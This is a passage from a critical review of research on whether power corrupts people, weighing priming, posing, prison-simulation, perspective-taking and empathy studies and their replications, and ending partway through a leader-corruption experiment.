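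Their main proposal is that recall works when the memory comes easily, so a failed replication may only mean that participants had to search for a memory. Two of their experiments support this, but they also weaken the case for recall as a general tool. In one, 146 people said how quickly they would obey a landlord's request to move out. In the other, 100 people judged how acceptable it was to speed when late for an appointment. Recalling power had no clear overall effect in either experiment. It made people more disobedient and more tolerant of speeding only if they reported that the memory had come easily. Participants gave those reports after the outcome was measured, and people who remember power easily may differ in other ways, for example by having held more of it.

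### Golf putts and reputations

In a 2012 German study, Burgmer and Englich found that participants who had written about a time they had power sank more golf putts than a control group, with an effect size of 0.71. They found a similar effect with darts. These are very large effects for a few minutes of writing. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment with 73 students at an American university. Students who recalled power sank an average of 4.25 putts out of eight, and the others sank 4.05. Both groups did better than the German participants, so the researchers suspected that the task was too easy. They doubled the distance and tested 70 more students. This time the power group averaged 2.31 putts and the control group 1.71, a difference that chance could easily explain.

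Cusack and colleagues also had people trace shapes online while seeing an inverted image of their movements. Across all the motor tasks, with 603 participants, the effect was 0.09 standard deviations (interval −0.07 to 0.22). Adding the two original experiments raises the estimate to 0.19, so a small benefit remains possible.

In the first golf replication, the students asked to write about a time they had power followed the instructions. Raters gave their essays 5.4 out of 8 for power and the control essays only 1.3. But these students did not report having felt much more in charge of the situation than the control group did (3.5 and 3.3 out of 5).

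Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell had the same problem in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, which studied a question much closer to morality. They reasoned that powerful people are hard to punish, so feeling powerful should make people care less about what others think of them. They preregistered three experiments, each with about 300 people. In the first, students who recalled having power felt no more powerful than a control group. In the second, the word-fragment task also failed to change participants' sense of power, so neither experiment could test the idea.

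In the third experiment, the researchers asked participants to describe the memory in much more detail and made clear that they wanted to know how powerful people felt at that moment. Recalling power now raised felt power from 4.37 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale. Concern for reputation was 5.10 in the high-power group and 5.00 in the control group, a negligible difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Participants who found the memory easy to retrieve did not get a bigger boost in felt power, contrary to what one would expect from the account in Lammers and colleagues. Imada and colleagues caution that people may have recalled power as a responsibility, and that having targets who can't retaliate may matter more than feeling powerful. Someone who writes about an old job can still lose her reputation today, so the result is weak evidence about people who really are beyond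 punishment.

Heller and Ullrich's *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (2017) also found that recall did not reliably make people feel powerful. The replication database FORRT lists one attempt, by students, to repeat *From Power to Inaction*, a study of how power affects people with mixed feelings, and records it as failed. *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers' reply to Mayiwar and Lai's 2019 replication of their work on stereotyping, argued that an unreliable measure explained the weaker results and that the data largely supported the original findings. Recall can work, and Khademi's pretests found that it had a substantial effect on felt power. But these cases show that researchers can't assume it has worked, and that a change in feeling often has no visible effect on anything else.

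### Power posing

The most famous method, holding expansive poses, has done worst. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported an experiment in which 42 people held either two expansive or two contracted poses for a minute each. Afterwards, the expansive group had higher testosterone and lower cortisol, a stress hormone. They also felt more powerful and were more willing to gamble. Cuddy's 2012 TED talk popularized the idea as advice for job interviews.

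Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015. Expansive poses made people say they felt more powerful, but had no effect on hormones or risk-taking. A set of further studies in 2017 had similar results, and according to Khademi and colleagues, the replications found an effect only on self-reported feelings of power. Lammers and colleagues pointed out that Ranehill's participants held each pose for three minutes, which may have felt awkward. In 2016 Carney withdrew her support for the work in a statement on her university web page. "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real," she wrote, and described how flexible choices in the original analysis had helped to produce the result. Cuddy continued to defend the effect on feelings.

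Two later meta-analyses support only some of the claims about posture. *Dominance and Prestige* (2022), by Robert Körner and colleagues, found that posture affects how people say they feel, but not their hormones or other bodily measures. It also found some effects on behavior, but these were less robust and may partly reflect publication bias. *Expansive and Contractive Postures and Movement* (2022), by Emma Elkjær and colleagues, concluded that the difference comes mainly from the contracted poses, so slumping may make people feel worse, while expansive poses may do little to make them feel better. Posture experiments are therefore a poor way to test the effects of power.

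### Prison guards

Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment has probably persuaded more people that power corrupts than the priming studies have. The review *Power and Consumer Behavior* counts it among social psychology's most seminal works. In August 1971, Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, woke them at night and punished them with push-ups, and several prisoners broke down. Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days. He concluded that the situation had turned ordinary people cruel.

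The guards in the Stanford Prison Experiment were randomly assigned, but they received instructions as well as power, which weakens the evidence that power changed them. Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), which drew on the archives and interviews with 15 participants, found that the researchers had told the guards precisely how to treat prisoners. Many of the rules came from an earlier simulation run by Zimbardo's students. One of those students, now acting as warden, urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards had not understood that they were also subjects of the experiment. Their harshness may therefore reflect obedience, or a wish to help with the research, as much as the effect of power.

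Zimbardo replied that no one had told the guards to be cruel. He said they were given a general request to be firm, chose their own methods, and invented the worst abuses themselves. He also pointed out that guards behaved very differently from one another, and that some stayed kind. These points have some force, because instructions to be tough don't explain every humiliation. But the study had no comparison group of guards with the same power and no such encouragement, so it can't show how much of the cruelty came from power. The differences between guards would also fit Guinote's idea that power amplifies the tendencies people already have.

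The closest study to that comparison is the BBC prison study, which Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran in 2001 and described in *Rethinking the Psychology of Tyranny* (2006). They assigned 15 men to be guards or prisoners, and did not act as prison staff or coach the guards to be harsh. The guards were uneasy about their authority and could not agree on how to use it. The prisoners became more united and brought the system down on the sixth day. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune, but it soon began to fail, and some of the men planned a much harsher regime. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day.

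Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. The cameras are a problem, because men who expect millions of viewers have a good reason to behave. The study also had only one group of 15 men. It still shows that giving people a guard's uniform and powers isn't enough to make them brutal, though not what the same men would have done unobserved or after a year in the job.

### How much weight each method deserves

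The outcome matters as well as the method. A recall experiment in which people divide real money can be more informative than a role experiment in which they say how they would divide it. Sample size, preregistration and a neutral comparison group also count for a lot. With those things equal, this order seems reasonable:

1. Real control over money or other things that participants value, with neutral instructions. This is actual power, it gives the least away about the hypothesis, and the researchers know exactly what the powerful person controls. The stakes are usually small and the power brief.
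2. Assigned roles in which the boss's decisions affect what the subordinate gets. These also involve actual power, and often contact between the two people. Titles such as "manager" suggest how to behave, so some of the effect may be acting.
3. Roles without consequences. Researchers can still observe how one person treats another, but the script may be doing most of the work, and treating the subordinate badly costs him nothing.
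4. Recalled power. It sometimes makes people feel powerful, and it can test ideas about that feeling. Its results are more convincing when the outcome is unobtrusive, like the fan, or costly to fake. Much of the work on perspective-taking relies on it, including the best-known study, in which people drew a letter E on their foreheads.
5. Word tasks. They give participants no power, and in the preregistered test by Imada and colleagues they did not even produce the feeling.
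6. Poses. Their main reliable effect is on what people say they feel, and even that may come from slumping.

The Stanford prison experiment is weaker evidence about power than the role experiments, because the researchers gave the guards power and also told them to be tough. It is still useful as a record of what some guards did when people in authority wanted them to be harsh.

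## Whether power makes people worse at seeing other viewpoints

The best-known evidence that power makes people worse at seeing other viewpoints comes from Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006). *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reported four experiments and a correlational study. The experiments used priming and gave no one real power.

### The letter E

In the first experiment, students recalled either having power or being under someone else's power, then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Some drew a self-oriented E, as if reading it from inside their own head, which makes it backward to anyone facing them, while others drew it so that another person could read it. Of the 24 students who had recalled having power, 8 (33 percent) drew the self-oriented E, compared with 4 of the 33 (12 percent) who had recalled being under someone else's power.

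The difference is 21 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is the square root of (0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 24) + (0.121 × 0.879 ÷ 33), or about 0.112. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −1 to 43 points. The result is compatible with no effect and with an effect that raises the share of self-oriented letters from 12 percent to more than half. If two of the eight students who drew self-oriented letters in the group of 24 had drawn them the other way, the shares would have been 25 and 12 percent.

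An experiment of this size would also usually miss a modest effect. If power raised the share from 12 to 22 percent, researchers with 24 people in one group and 33 in the other would get a statistically significant result only about one time in six. They would need about 220 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Even if the difference is real, it's hard to interpret. The study had no neutral group, so recalling powerlessness may have caused the whole difference. And two thirds of the students in the high-power group still drew the letter so that other people could read it.

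### The sarcastic message and the faces

The second pair of experiments, 2a and 2b, tested whether people remember that others don't have the same information they do. In 2a, 42 students did one of the two recall tasks and then imagined going with a colleague to a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The meal was poor. Afterwards the colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend, who hadn't been there, had no obvious way to tell.

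The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. The average rating was 3.74 among those who had recalled having power and 4.84 among those who had recalled powerlessness. The powerful group was more likely to forget that the friend lacked their information. The effect size was 0.77, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.41, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to very large. Experiment 2b found an effect in the same direction.

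In the third experiment, participants looked at photographs of faces and identified the emotion in each. People who had recalled having power made more mistakes than a control group. This tests empathic accuracy, not perspective-taking. The control group makes the result more useful than the letter-E result, because subordination can't explain the difference. In the correlational study, people who described themselves as more powerful also said they were less inclined to take other people's perspectives. That could be a selection effect, and it relies on self-reports, which may be inaccurate for people who are bad at perspective-taking.

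### Repeating the message experiment

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated experiment 2a on a far larger scale. They mainly wanted to test whether psychology experiments work less well late in the semester, when student volunteers are supposedly tired and careless. They chose ten published effects, including the effect of power on perspective-taking, and tested them with students at 20 American and Canadian universities and with an online sample. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and thank Galinsky and Ena Inesi, another of the original experimenters, for suggestions on the design. They preregistered the analysis.

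The message experiment had 2,969 participants, about 70 times as many as the original. Those who had recalled having power gave an average sincerity rating of 3.75, compared with 3.80 for those who had recalled being powerless. The effect size was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. If the original estimate of 0.77 were right, a randomly chosen person from the powerless group would do better than one from the powerful group about 71 times in 100. At the top of the new interval, the figure would be about 53 in 100. Ebersole and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that power affects perspective-taking.

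In the replication, the high-power and low-power groups both averaged almost the same as the original high-power group. The results differ because students who recalled powerlessness did unusually well in the original experiment but not in the replication. The original experiment had only about 20 such students, so a few thoughtful people could have produced the difference between its groups by chance.

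Combining the two studies changes little, because weighting each by its precision makes the replication count for about 85 times as much as the original. The pooled effect is about 0.04.

Several common explanations for a failed replication don't fit the data. Results varied between sites no more than chance would predict, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on the kind of student or the local setting. Only one of the 21 samples had a significant result in the expected direction. The effect was no larger among people who wrote longer essays about power, and it didn't depend on whether the task came early or late in the session. Although 37 percent of students failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, passing it made no reliable difference to the effect of power. Participants were also attentive enough to show a strong Stroop effect (effect size 0.88), in which people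 name a word's color more slowly when the word spells a different color.

### What defenders of the original finding can say

Galinsky and Magee returned to the subject with Derek Rucker in *Power and Perspective-Taking* (2016), a two-page article in the same journal. The argument by Lammers and colleagues that recall works only if the memory comes easily could also apply here. They suggested that during finals week, when professors are deciding their grades, students might struggle to remember having power.

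The Many Labs data provide a test of that suggestion because the project was designed to compare students across the semester. The effect of power on the message task didn't change with the date. This isn't decisive, because Ebersole and colleagues compared dates, not how easily each student remembered. But difficult recall also seems unlikely to explain such a complete failure, since people on average found the recall task fairly easy in all four of the experiments by Lammers and colleagues.

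A better objection is that "Marvelous, just marvelous" sounds sarcastic to many people even if they know nothing about the meal, and a friend might know that the colleague is always sarcastic. A participant could consider the friend's viewpoint carefully and still predict that the friend would recognize the sarcasm. If many did, the task would measure perspective-taking poorly and could hide a real effect. However, this objection also weakens the original experiment, which used the same message.

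Ebersole and colleagues tested one version of one task and say their results can't settle whether the wider theory is true. They didn't repeat the letter-E or faces experiments. The replication database FORRT lists a single failed replication for the whole 2006 paper, which could give the impression that all its experiments had failed to replicate.

### Repeating the letter E

Psychologists at Dominican University repeated the letter-E experiment once in person and twice online, with American and British participants (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*). Results leaned in the predicted direction in the online American sample but not in the other two. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

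An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the original experiment, the odds of a self-oriented E were 8 to 16 in the high-power group and 4 to 29 in the low-power group, which gives a ratio of about 3.6. The conference abstract doesn't specify which group's odds were divided by the other's. If the high-power odds were divided by the low-power odds, as above, people who recalled power were slightly less likely to draw a self-oriented E. If the division was reversed, power raised the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and the upper end of the interval is about 1.8.

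Even on the reading that favors the original theory, 3.6 is far outside the interval, so the replications rule out an effect as large as the original estimate. A smaller effect remains possible, and a ratio of 1.8 would still raise 12 percent to about 20 percent, a difference worth knowing about. The replications are weaker evidence than the Many Labs result because the abstract gives neither sample sizes nor separate figures for the three samples.

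### Experiments in which power improved accuracy

In *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity* (2009), Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall reached the opposite conclusion from the 2006 paper. They defined interpersonal sensitivity as judging other people correctly, which is close to empathic accuracy. They ran four studies and tested this sensitivity differently in each.

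In three studies, participants with high power judged others more accurately than those with low power did. In the first, 76 participants interacted in positions of high or low power. In the second, 134 people saw words related to high power, low power or neither. In the third, 96 people recalled having power, lacking it, or something neutral. The researchers attributed part of the effect to power making people feel respected and proud.

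The third study in the 2009 paper and the 2006 faces experiment both had people recall past experiences of power and measured how accurately they read others, yet the results seem to conflict. In 2006, powerful people did worse than a control group, while the main finding in 2009 was that they did better than powerless people. Both results could be right if power harms accuracy and powerlessness harms it even more. But Fiske's theory predicts that powerlessness makes people better at reading others, because subordinates need to watch their superiors closely. The simpler possibility is that both effects are small and unstable, and that samples of this size produced opposite results by chance.

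The 2009 studies are more varied than the 2006 ones, and the first of them put people in positions of power instead of asking them to remember holding one. But their samples are still modest, and nobody has tried to replicate them on the scale of Many Labs 3. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the letter E study for its small sample but treat these results as established.

Hall, Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu analyzed a much larger body of research in a 2015 meta-analysis, *The Vertical Dimension of Social Relations and Accurate Interpersonal Perception*. They included studies of personality dominance, social class, rank and assigned power, and asked whether people higher on any of these perceived others more or less accurately. On average, people higher up were very slightly more accurate, but the results varied widely between studies.

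This is strong evidence against the view that powerful people generally read others badly, but it bears less directly on whether power changes people. Much of the research measured existing differences, so if perceptive people are more likely to be promoted, that could hide a decline in their perceptiveness afterwards. The average is also hard to interpret because it combines power with class and dominance, especially since some separate studies find that people of lower class read emotions better.

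Accuracy also depends on the person being read. A boss who can show irritation freely is easier to read than an assistant who has good reasons to hide hers. If the assistant reads the boss more accurately than the boss reads her, she may have an easier task rather than more skill. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to have both judge the same strangers.

### Respect and control pull in different directions

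Steven Blader, Aiwa Shirako and Ya-Ru Chen separated power from status in *Looking Out From the Top* (2016). They found that status increased perspective-taking and power reduced it, the same pattern Blader and Chen had found for fairness. They argue that people with status have a reason to keep considering others' viewpoints because they depend on others' good opinion, while people who control resources can get compliance without it.

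These findings support a version of the original claim, since power did reduce perspective-taking. They also suggest that some of the improved accuracy in the 2009 results may have come from status, if power improved accuracy partly because people felt respected. For example, a participant who remembers being captain of a popular team remembers being admired as well as having control, while one who was an unpopular supervisor remembers mostly the control.

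Status and power usually go together in real organizations, so opposite effects may have partly canceled out in the 2015 meta-analysis. This is still a hypothesis, and the contrast between status and power needs a large preregistered test in which some participants have control but not respect, and others have the reverse.

### Unable or not bothering

People can miss someone else's viewpoint because they can't work it out or because they don't try. For example, a department head might schedule a meeting for 5 p.m., forgetting that two of her staff pick up their children then. If a colleague asks who will find that difficult and she names both at once, she had the ability but didn't use it, and a reminder would solve the problem. If she still has no idea after thinking about it, she may lack the knowledge or the skill, and a reminder wouldn't be enough.

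The letter-E task measures only inclination, since anyone who can write can draw an E for someone else to read if asked. The 2006 paper describes the result as a reduced inclination to spontaneously adopt another person's visual perspective. The faces experiment comes closer to measuring ability because its participants knew they had to identify emotions, but a confident person with nothing at stake might still answer quickly and carelessly. Paying participants for each correct answer would help separate ability from inclination, because if payment closed the gap, the powerful participants must already have been able to read the faces.

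In the fourth of the 2009 studies, Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall had 157 people identify with an egoistic, an empathic or a neutral style of leadership. People with high power were more accurate when they adopted the empathic style than the egoistic one. People can't gain a skill they lack from an instruction that takes a minute to read, so some of the difference must come from effort or attention. This is consistent with the experiments by Overbeck and Park, in which powerful participants were better at telling people apart when they felt responsible for them.

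Amie Gordon and Serena Chen studied romantic couples in *Does Power Help or Hurt?* (2013). Power was associated with worse perspective-taking among people who focused on themselves, but not among those who focused on their partner. If power caused a general loss of ability, both groups should have been affected. The result fits Guinote's theory that power magnifies the goals people already have. However, a romantic partner can leave, which gives even the more powerful person a reason to pay attention that a boss with easily replaced staff may lack.

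This evidence suggests that when powerful people overlook others' viewpoints, it is mostly because they don't try to see them. But the studies were short or observed people at only one stage of their lives. Someone who never asks what his staff think will know less about them each year, and might eventually be unable to say what they think even if he tried.

### The evidence taken together

The general claim that power makes people worse at seeing other viewpoints has little support. The letter-E experiment is the only one that researchers have repeated with thousands of people, and the effect was close to zero. An effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely for that task, and the true effect, if there is one, is much smaller than the original experiment suggested. Across many studies of empathic accuracy, the average slightly favors people in higher positions. These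 results don't rule out a large effect of real and lasting power, because most of the experiments only had people recall having power.

The findings better fit the narrower claim that power removes one reason to think about other people, which is needing something from them, and that people with no other reason then do it less. That would explain why self-focus, respect and responsibility seem to matter so much. But the studies behind this claim are mostly small, and some are of a kind that failed when researchers repeated it at scale. The narrower claim is a reasonable hypothesis with some evidence, but it is considerably less certain than the original claim once seemed.

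## Whether power dulls the response to suffering

A powerful person can understand that someone is suffering and still not be moved by it. Being moved has two parts. Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Role of external factors in affect sharing and their neural bases*, distinguish affect-sharing, which means feeling something like what the other person feels, from empathic concern, or compassion. A nurse who panics because a patient panics is sharing the patient's feeling, while one who stays calm and wants to help is showing compassion. Most of the brain research on power concerns affect-sharing, or something even further from compassion.

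### Four measures of an emotional response

The simplest measure is self-report, in which people hear or see someone suffer and then rate how touched, sympathetic or distressed they feel. It is the only one of the four measures in which people report their compassion directly, but they can misjudge their feelings or give the answer that makes them look good. In *Social class affects neural empathic responses*, Varnum, Blais and colleagues (2015) found that people of higher social class described themselves as more empathetic but had weaker brain responses to faces in pain. Their study was about class, not power, and it can't establish which of the two measures was wrong.

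A second measure is respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the extent to which the heart speeds up slightly when a person breathes in and slows when she breathes out. It reflects how strongly the vagus nerve is slowing the heart. It tends to rise when people deliberately control their emotions, so a rise during a sad story suggests that the listener is calming herself. She may be doing so to shut the speaker out or to stay composed enough to keep listening.

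Electrodes on the scalp provide a third measure. Researchers show people many pictures of hands or feet, some of them being hurt, and average the brain's electrical response to each kind of picture. These averages contain a series of waves called event-related potentials. Researchers often treat the early waves, such as N2, as an automatic emotional reaction and a later wave, P3, as a more deliberate evaluation. A bigger wave for painful pictures means that the brain distinguished them from harmless ones, which it can do without any sympathy. Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Approach or Avoidance*, interpret larger N2 waves as self-protective avoidance rather than concern for the person hurt.

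The fourth measure is motor resonance. A magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls the thumb makes the thumb muscle twitch, and watching someone else use the same muscle often makes the twitch larger. The increase indicates how much the viewer's motor system is responding to the movement. Motor resonance is linked to empathy by the theory that people understand others partly by reproducing their states. However, even sharing another person's emotional state is usually considered necessary but not sufficient for empathy, as Galang (2020) explains in *Pain Observation, Empathy, and the Sensorimotor System*.

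### Strangers who told each other about painful events

The best-known study of power and compassion, *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues, 2008), used the first two measures. It put 118 students into same-sex pairs of strangers, about two feet apart. Each student spent about five minutes telling the other about an event from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. Nearly a third of the stories were about death or serious illness, and others were about breakups, divorce or loneliness. After each story, the speaker rated their own distress. The listener rated their own distress and compassion, and how distressed the speaker had seemed.

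The more distress a speaker reported, the more distress and compassion listeners with a low sense of power felt (coefficients of 0.36 and 0.31). Among listeners with a high sense of power, neither feeling rose with the speaker's distress (−0.02 and −0.19, both compatible with zero). Independent raters judged that the high-power listeners had heard slightly more intense stories, so milder stories can't explain the difference.

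Respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the heart measure, showed the reverse pattern, rising with the speaker's distress in high-power listeners but not reliably in low-power ones. Van Kleef and his colleagues tentatively suggest that the high-power listeners were protecting themselves from the speaker's distress.

These results are statistically fragile. The coefficient for the difference between high-power and low-power listeners was −0.20 for distress (95 percent interval from about −0.40 to just under zero) and −0.25 for compassion (about −0.44 to −0.06). Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, although the study is almost 18 years old.

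A bigger problem is that the researchers measured how powerful students felt instead of assigning them power. Before the conversations, students rated statements about their relationships in general, such as "I think I have a great deal of power" and "My wishes do not carry much weight." Neither person in a pair controlled anything the other wanted. The average score was 5.19 out of 7, and even a student one standard deviation below average would have scored about 4.3, above the midpoint. So the "low-power" listeners were mostly people who felt a little less influential than their classmates.

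Van Kleef and colleagues point out that their design can't rule out other causes. Students who feel influential may already have plenty of friends and little interest in making another, or they may not want a stranger's story to spoil a good mood. Pacific Standard's *Power Reduces Compassion* presented a correlation as a cause when it said that power "definitely dulls our emotional response to other people's suffering."

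The study shows that accuracy in judging the speaker's distress does not explain why low-power listeners responded to it more strongly. Listeners with a high sense of power judged it about as accurately as the others did. The correlation between the speaker's rating and the listener's guess was 0.22 in one group and 0.24 in the other, so neither group was very accurate. The groups did differ in how much they wanted to get to know the speaker, and the low-power listeners' stronger response disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. That fits social distance theory, in which people who need others less also respond to them less. However, the listeners rated their interest in friendship after the conversation, and being moved by the speaker's story may have made them want to befriend her.

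### The hand and the rubber ball

Popular accounts that say power changes or even damages the brain mostly go back to one experiment, which Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi reported in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014). They randomly assigned people to a high-power, low-power or neutral version of the recall task, then used magnetic pulses to measure their motor resonance as they watched videos of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. According to a press release from Wilfrid Laurier University, where two of the three researchers worked, the high-power group had less motor resonance than the low-power group.

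That comparison does not show whether recalling power reduced the response or recalling powerlessness increased it. The sample was also small. *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014), an article in the University of Toronto student newspaper The Varsity, mentions calls to repeat the experiment with more people.

The experiment would be weak evidence about compassion even with a thousand participants, because the videos showed a hand squeezing a ball and nobody suffering. The usual argument has to go from motor resonance to imitation, from imitation to shared feeling, and from shared feeling to concern. Even for the first step, Hogeveen's earlier thesis, *Investigating the Relationship Between Motor Resonance and Nonconscious Mimicry* (2010), reported only a moderate correlation between motor resonance and how much people copied others.

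The motor system's response to actual pain is even harder to interpret. Galang, a doctoral student of Obhi's, found that motor activity increased when people watched a needle stab a hand, contrary to earlier results. The increase didn't predict how quickly people reacted afterwards. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two way video interactions* (2026), a brain rhythm often used as a sign of mirroring did not vary with how much pain the other person was in. If these signals don't reliably follow pain, a small change in one of them during a video of a ball is very weak evidence of whether a person cares.

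No one seems to have repeated the 2014 experiment directly. The closest follow-up, from the same laboratory, is *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019). It compared students who had more Instagram followers than accounts they followed ("leaders") with students who had the reverse ("followers") as they watched similar videos. On average, watching the hand raised the muscle response by 14 percent among followers and lowered it by 26 percent among leaders. After exclusions, only 27 of the 38 students remained, 13 leaders and 14 followers. Having many Instagram followers is also closer to status than to power, and people who attract them may have been different to begin with.

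None of this is evidence of brain damage. Damage means an injury or a lasting loss of function, whereas the participants in 2014 had spent a few minutes writing about a memory. KMUW's *A Sense of Power Can Do a Number on Your Brain* (2013), a radio story, described the finding as evidence that power "fundamentally changes how the brain operates." But anything that changes how a person responds, including a cup of coffee or a sad song, also changes her brain activity. To find damage, researchers would have to examine people before they took power and again years later, then check whether any loss remained after they left office. Michael Inzlicht, one of the three researchers, told The Varsity that everyone has the mental capacity for empathy and that using it depends on motivation.

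### Responses to pictures of pain

Experiments with pictures of injuries have produced conflicting results. In *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019) gave 40 Chinese students the recall task, then showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations and asked them to rate the pain from 1 to 9.

Ma and colleagues found no evidence, in any of the waves they analyzed, that recalling power reduces the extra response to painful pictures over harmless ones. Such a reduction would be expected if power dulls the response to suffering. The ratings were also almost the same, with the high-power group rating painful pictures 4.5 points above harmless ones and the low-power group 4.4 points above.

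But with 19 people per group after exclusions, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was probably too small. They also conclude that power sharpens early visual processing of every picture, painful or not. That conclusion deserves little weight because it rests on a result that fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), in an analysis they changed after seeing the data.

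Another laboratory used a double-blind version of the recall task. The early N2 wave was larger for painful pictures in both groups, but the later P3 wave was larger for painful pictures only among people who had recalled having power. The researchers tentatively followed the usual interpretation of these waves, that power did not change the first emotional reaction but the powerful group then evaluated the pain more. This is close to the opposite of the popular claim that power dulls the response to suffering.

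Ekim Luo's work at Cambridge suggests the opposite. In the first two studies of her thesis, *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, people with a higher sense of power responded with less empathy to photographs of painful injections into a hand. These studies measured power by questionnaire, so they share the main weakness of van Kleef's. Two later studies randomly assigned people to be a powerful manager or a powerless subordinate, and another used the recall task and recorded people's brain responses to the same kind of photographs. *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, a conference poster by Luo and Schnall (2023), reported that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies and that the effect depended on personality. The role experiments would be the best evidence that power itself reduces empathy for pain if they hold up, but the poster's abstract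 gives no sample or effect sizes, and the work does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

One brain study, *Power corrupts co-operation* by Kanso, Hewstone and colleagues, did give people real control. Pairs did an attention task and learned after each round whether they had won or lost money. Some participants, chosen at random, had more say over how to divide the joint reward. Brain responses suggested that these participants were less motivated to attend to the task's targets than subordinates or a neutral group were, and power was also associated with less accurate performance. Subordination alone can't explain the difference, since participants with more power also differed from the neutral group. But this result concerns effort on a task rather than feeling for a partner, and losing a little money in a laboratory involves little suffering, if any.

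People who feel powerful may well be less moved by a stranger's pain, as van Kleef's and Luo's questionnaire studies both found. Whether power causes this is much less certain. The studies that assigned power to people are small, not published in full, or about something other than suffering. Ma's experiment found no reduction in the brain's response to painful pictures, and the double-blind experiment found a larger late response among people who had recalled having power. Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter, and it does not seem to include a large preregistered experiment that gives people real power and then measures their compassion for someone in distress.

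### Distance that serves a duty

Even if power dulls the emotional response to suffering, the dulling might be useful. A surgeon who shared every patient's pain would struggle to operate, and an officer in charge of a rescue has to decide which of the trapped people to reach first. In Gamble's terms, the surgeon needs less affect-sharing but can remain just as concerned for her patients. Powerful people make more decisions that hurt someone, so they may need this distance more than others.

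Some of van Kleef's results fit this defense. High-power listeners recognized distress as well as other listeners did, and their hearts showed more signs of calming when the speaker was more upset. But the surgeon is supposed to lose the distress and keep the compassion, and in these listeners neither rose with the speaker's distress. They also had no reason to keep their distance, since they had no decision to make and the researchers had asked them only to understand what the speaker had been through. Speakers felt less connected to them than to other listeners.

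This still doesn't establish that the high-power listeners cared less in any way that would matter to the speaker, because they had no opportunity to help. Suppose two hospital directors walk through a ward of patients in pain, and both report little distress. The first then moves nurses to that ward, even though she will miss a budget target and lose her bonus. The second moves them only when an inspection is due. Their questionnaire answers, heart rates and brain waves might be identical. To tell them apart, researchers would have to watch what each director does when helping is against her own interests and nobody is checking. A person can also feel less and help more, and one recent article is titled *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025).

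Useful detachment should also end when the task does. A surgeon who is calm during an operation can still feel for the family afterwards. If she can't, her detachment has become a habit that no longer helps the patient. Researchers could test this by asking powerful people to empathize and measuring whether their response to suffering returns. Galang found that people reacted faster after watching pain, and that telling them to empathize strengthened this effect, so at least some responses to suffering are under a person's control. Nobody seems to have tried this with people who have held power for years.

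Professions that rely on detachment also have procedures that partly substitute for emotional reactions. A triage officer can ignore the loudest screams because protocol requires her to treat the patient who is bleeding most. A commander may feel little about each casualty, but he receives casualty reports and has to answer for them. The same emotional distance is more dangerous in a powerful person without such procedures, because his own reaction may be the only thing that alerts him to a problem.

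## Whether power makes people more selfish, dishonest or hypocritical

The most informative experiments on selfishness give some participants real control over others' earnings and let them profit from that control. Researchers can then count how much money the powerful participants take from others, whereas they can't observe compassion directly.

### Leaders who could pay themselves more

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, worth real money, with followers in the same room. Leaders had either one or three followers and could choose from either three or four divisions of the points.

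| Choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (only on the longer list) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The instructions did not call any option selfish or generous. For every five points a leader gained from a selfish choice, the followers lost six between them, so the group's total fell. Leaders didn't know that other leaders had more or less power than they did, which made the hypothesis hard to guess.

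A leader with one follower and three options had an estimated 39 percent chance of choosing selfishly. The estimate was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with more than three options, and 78 percent with both.

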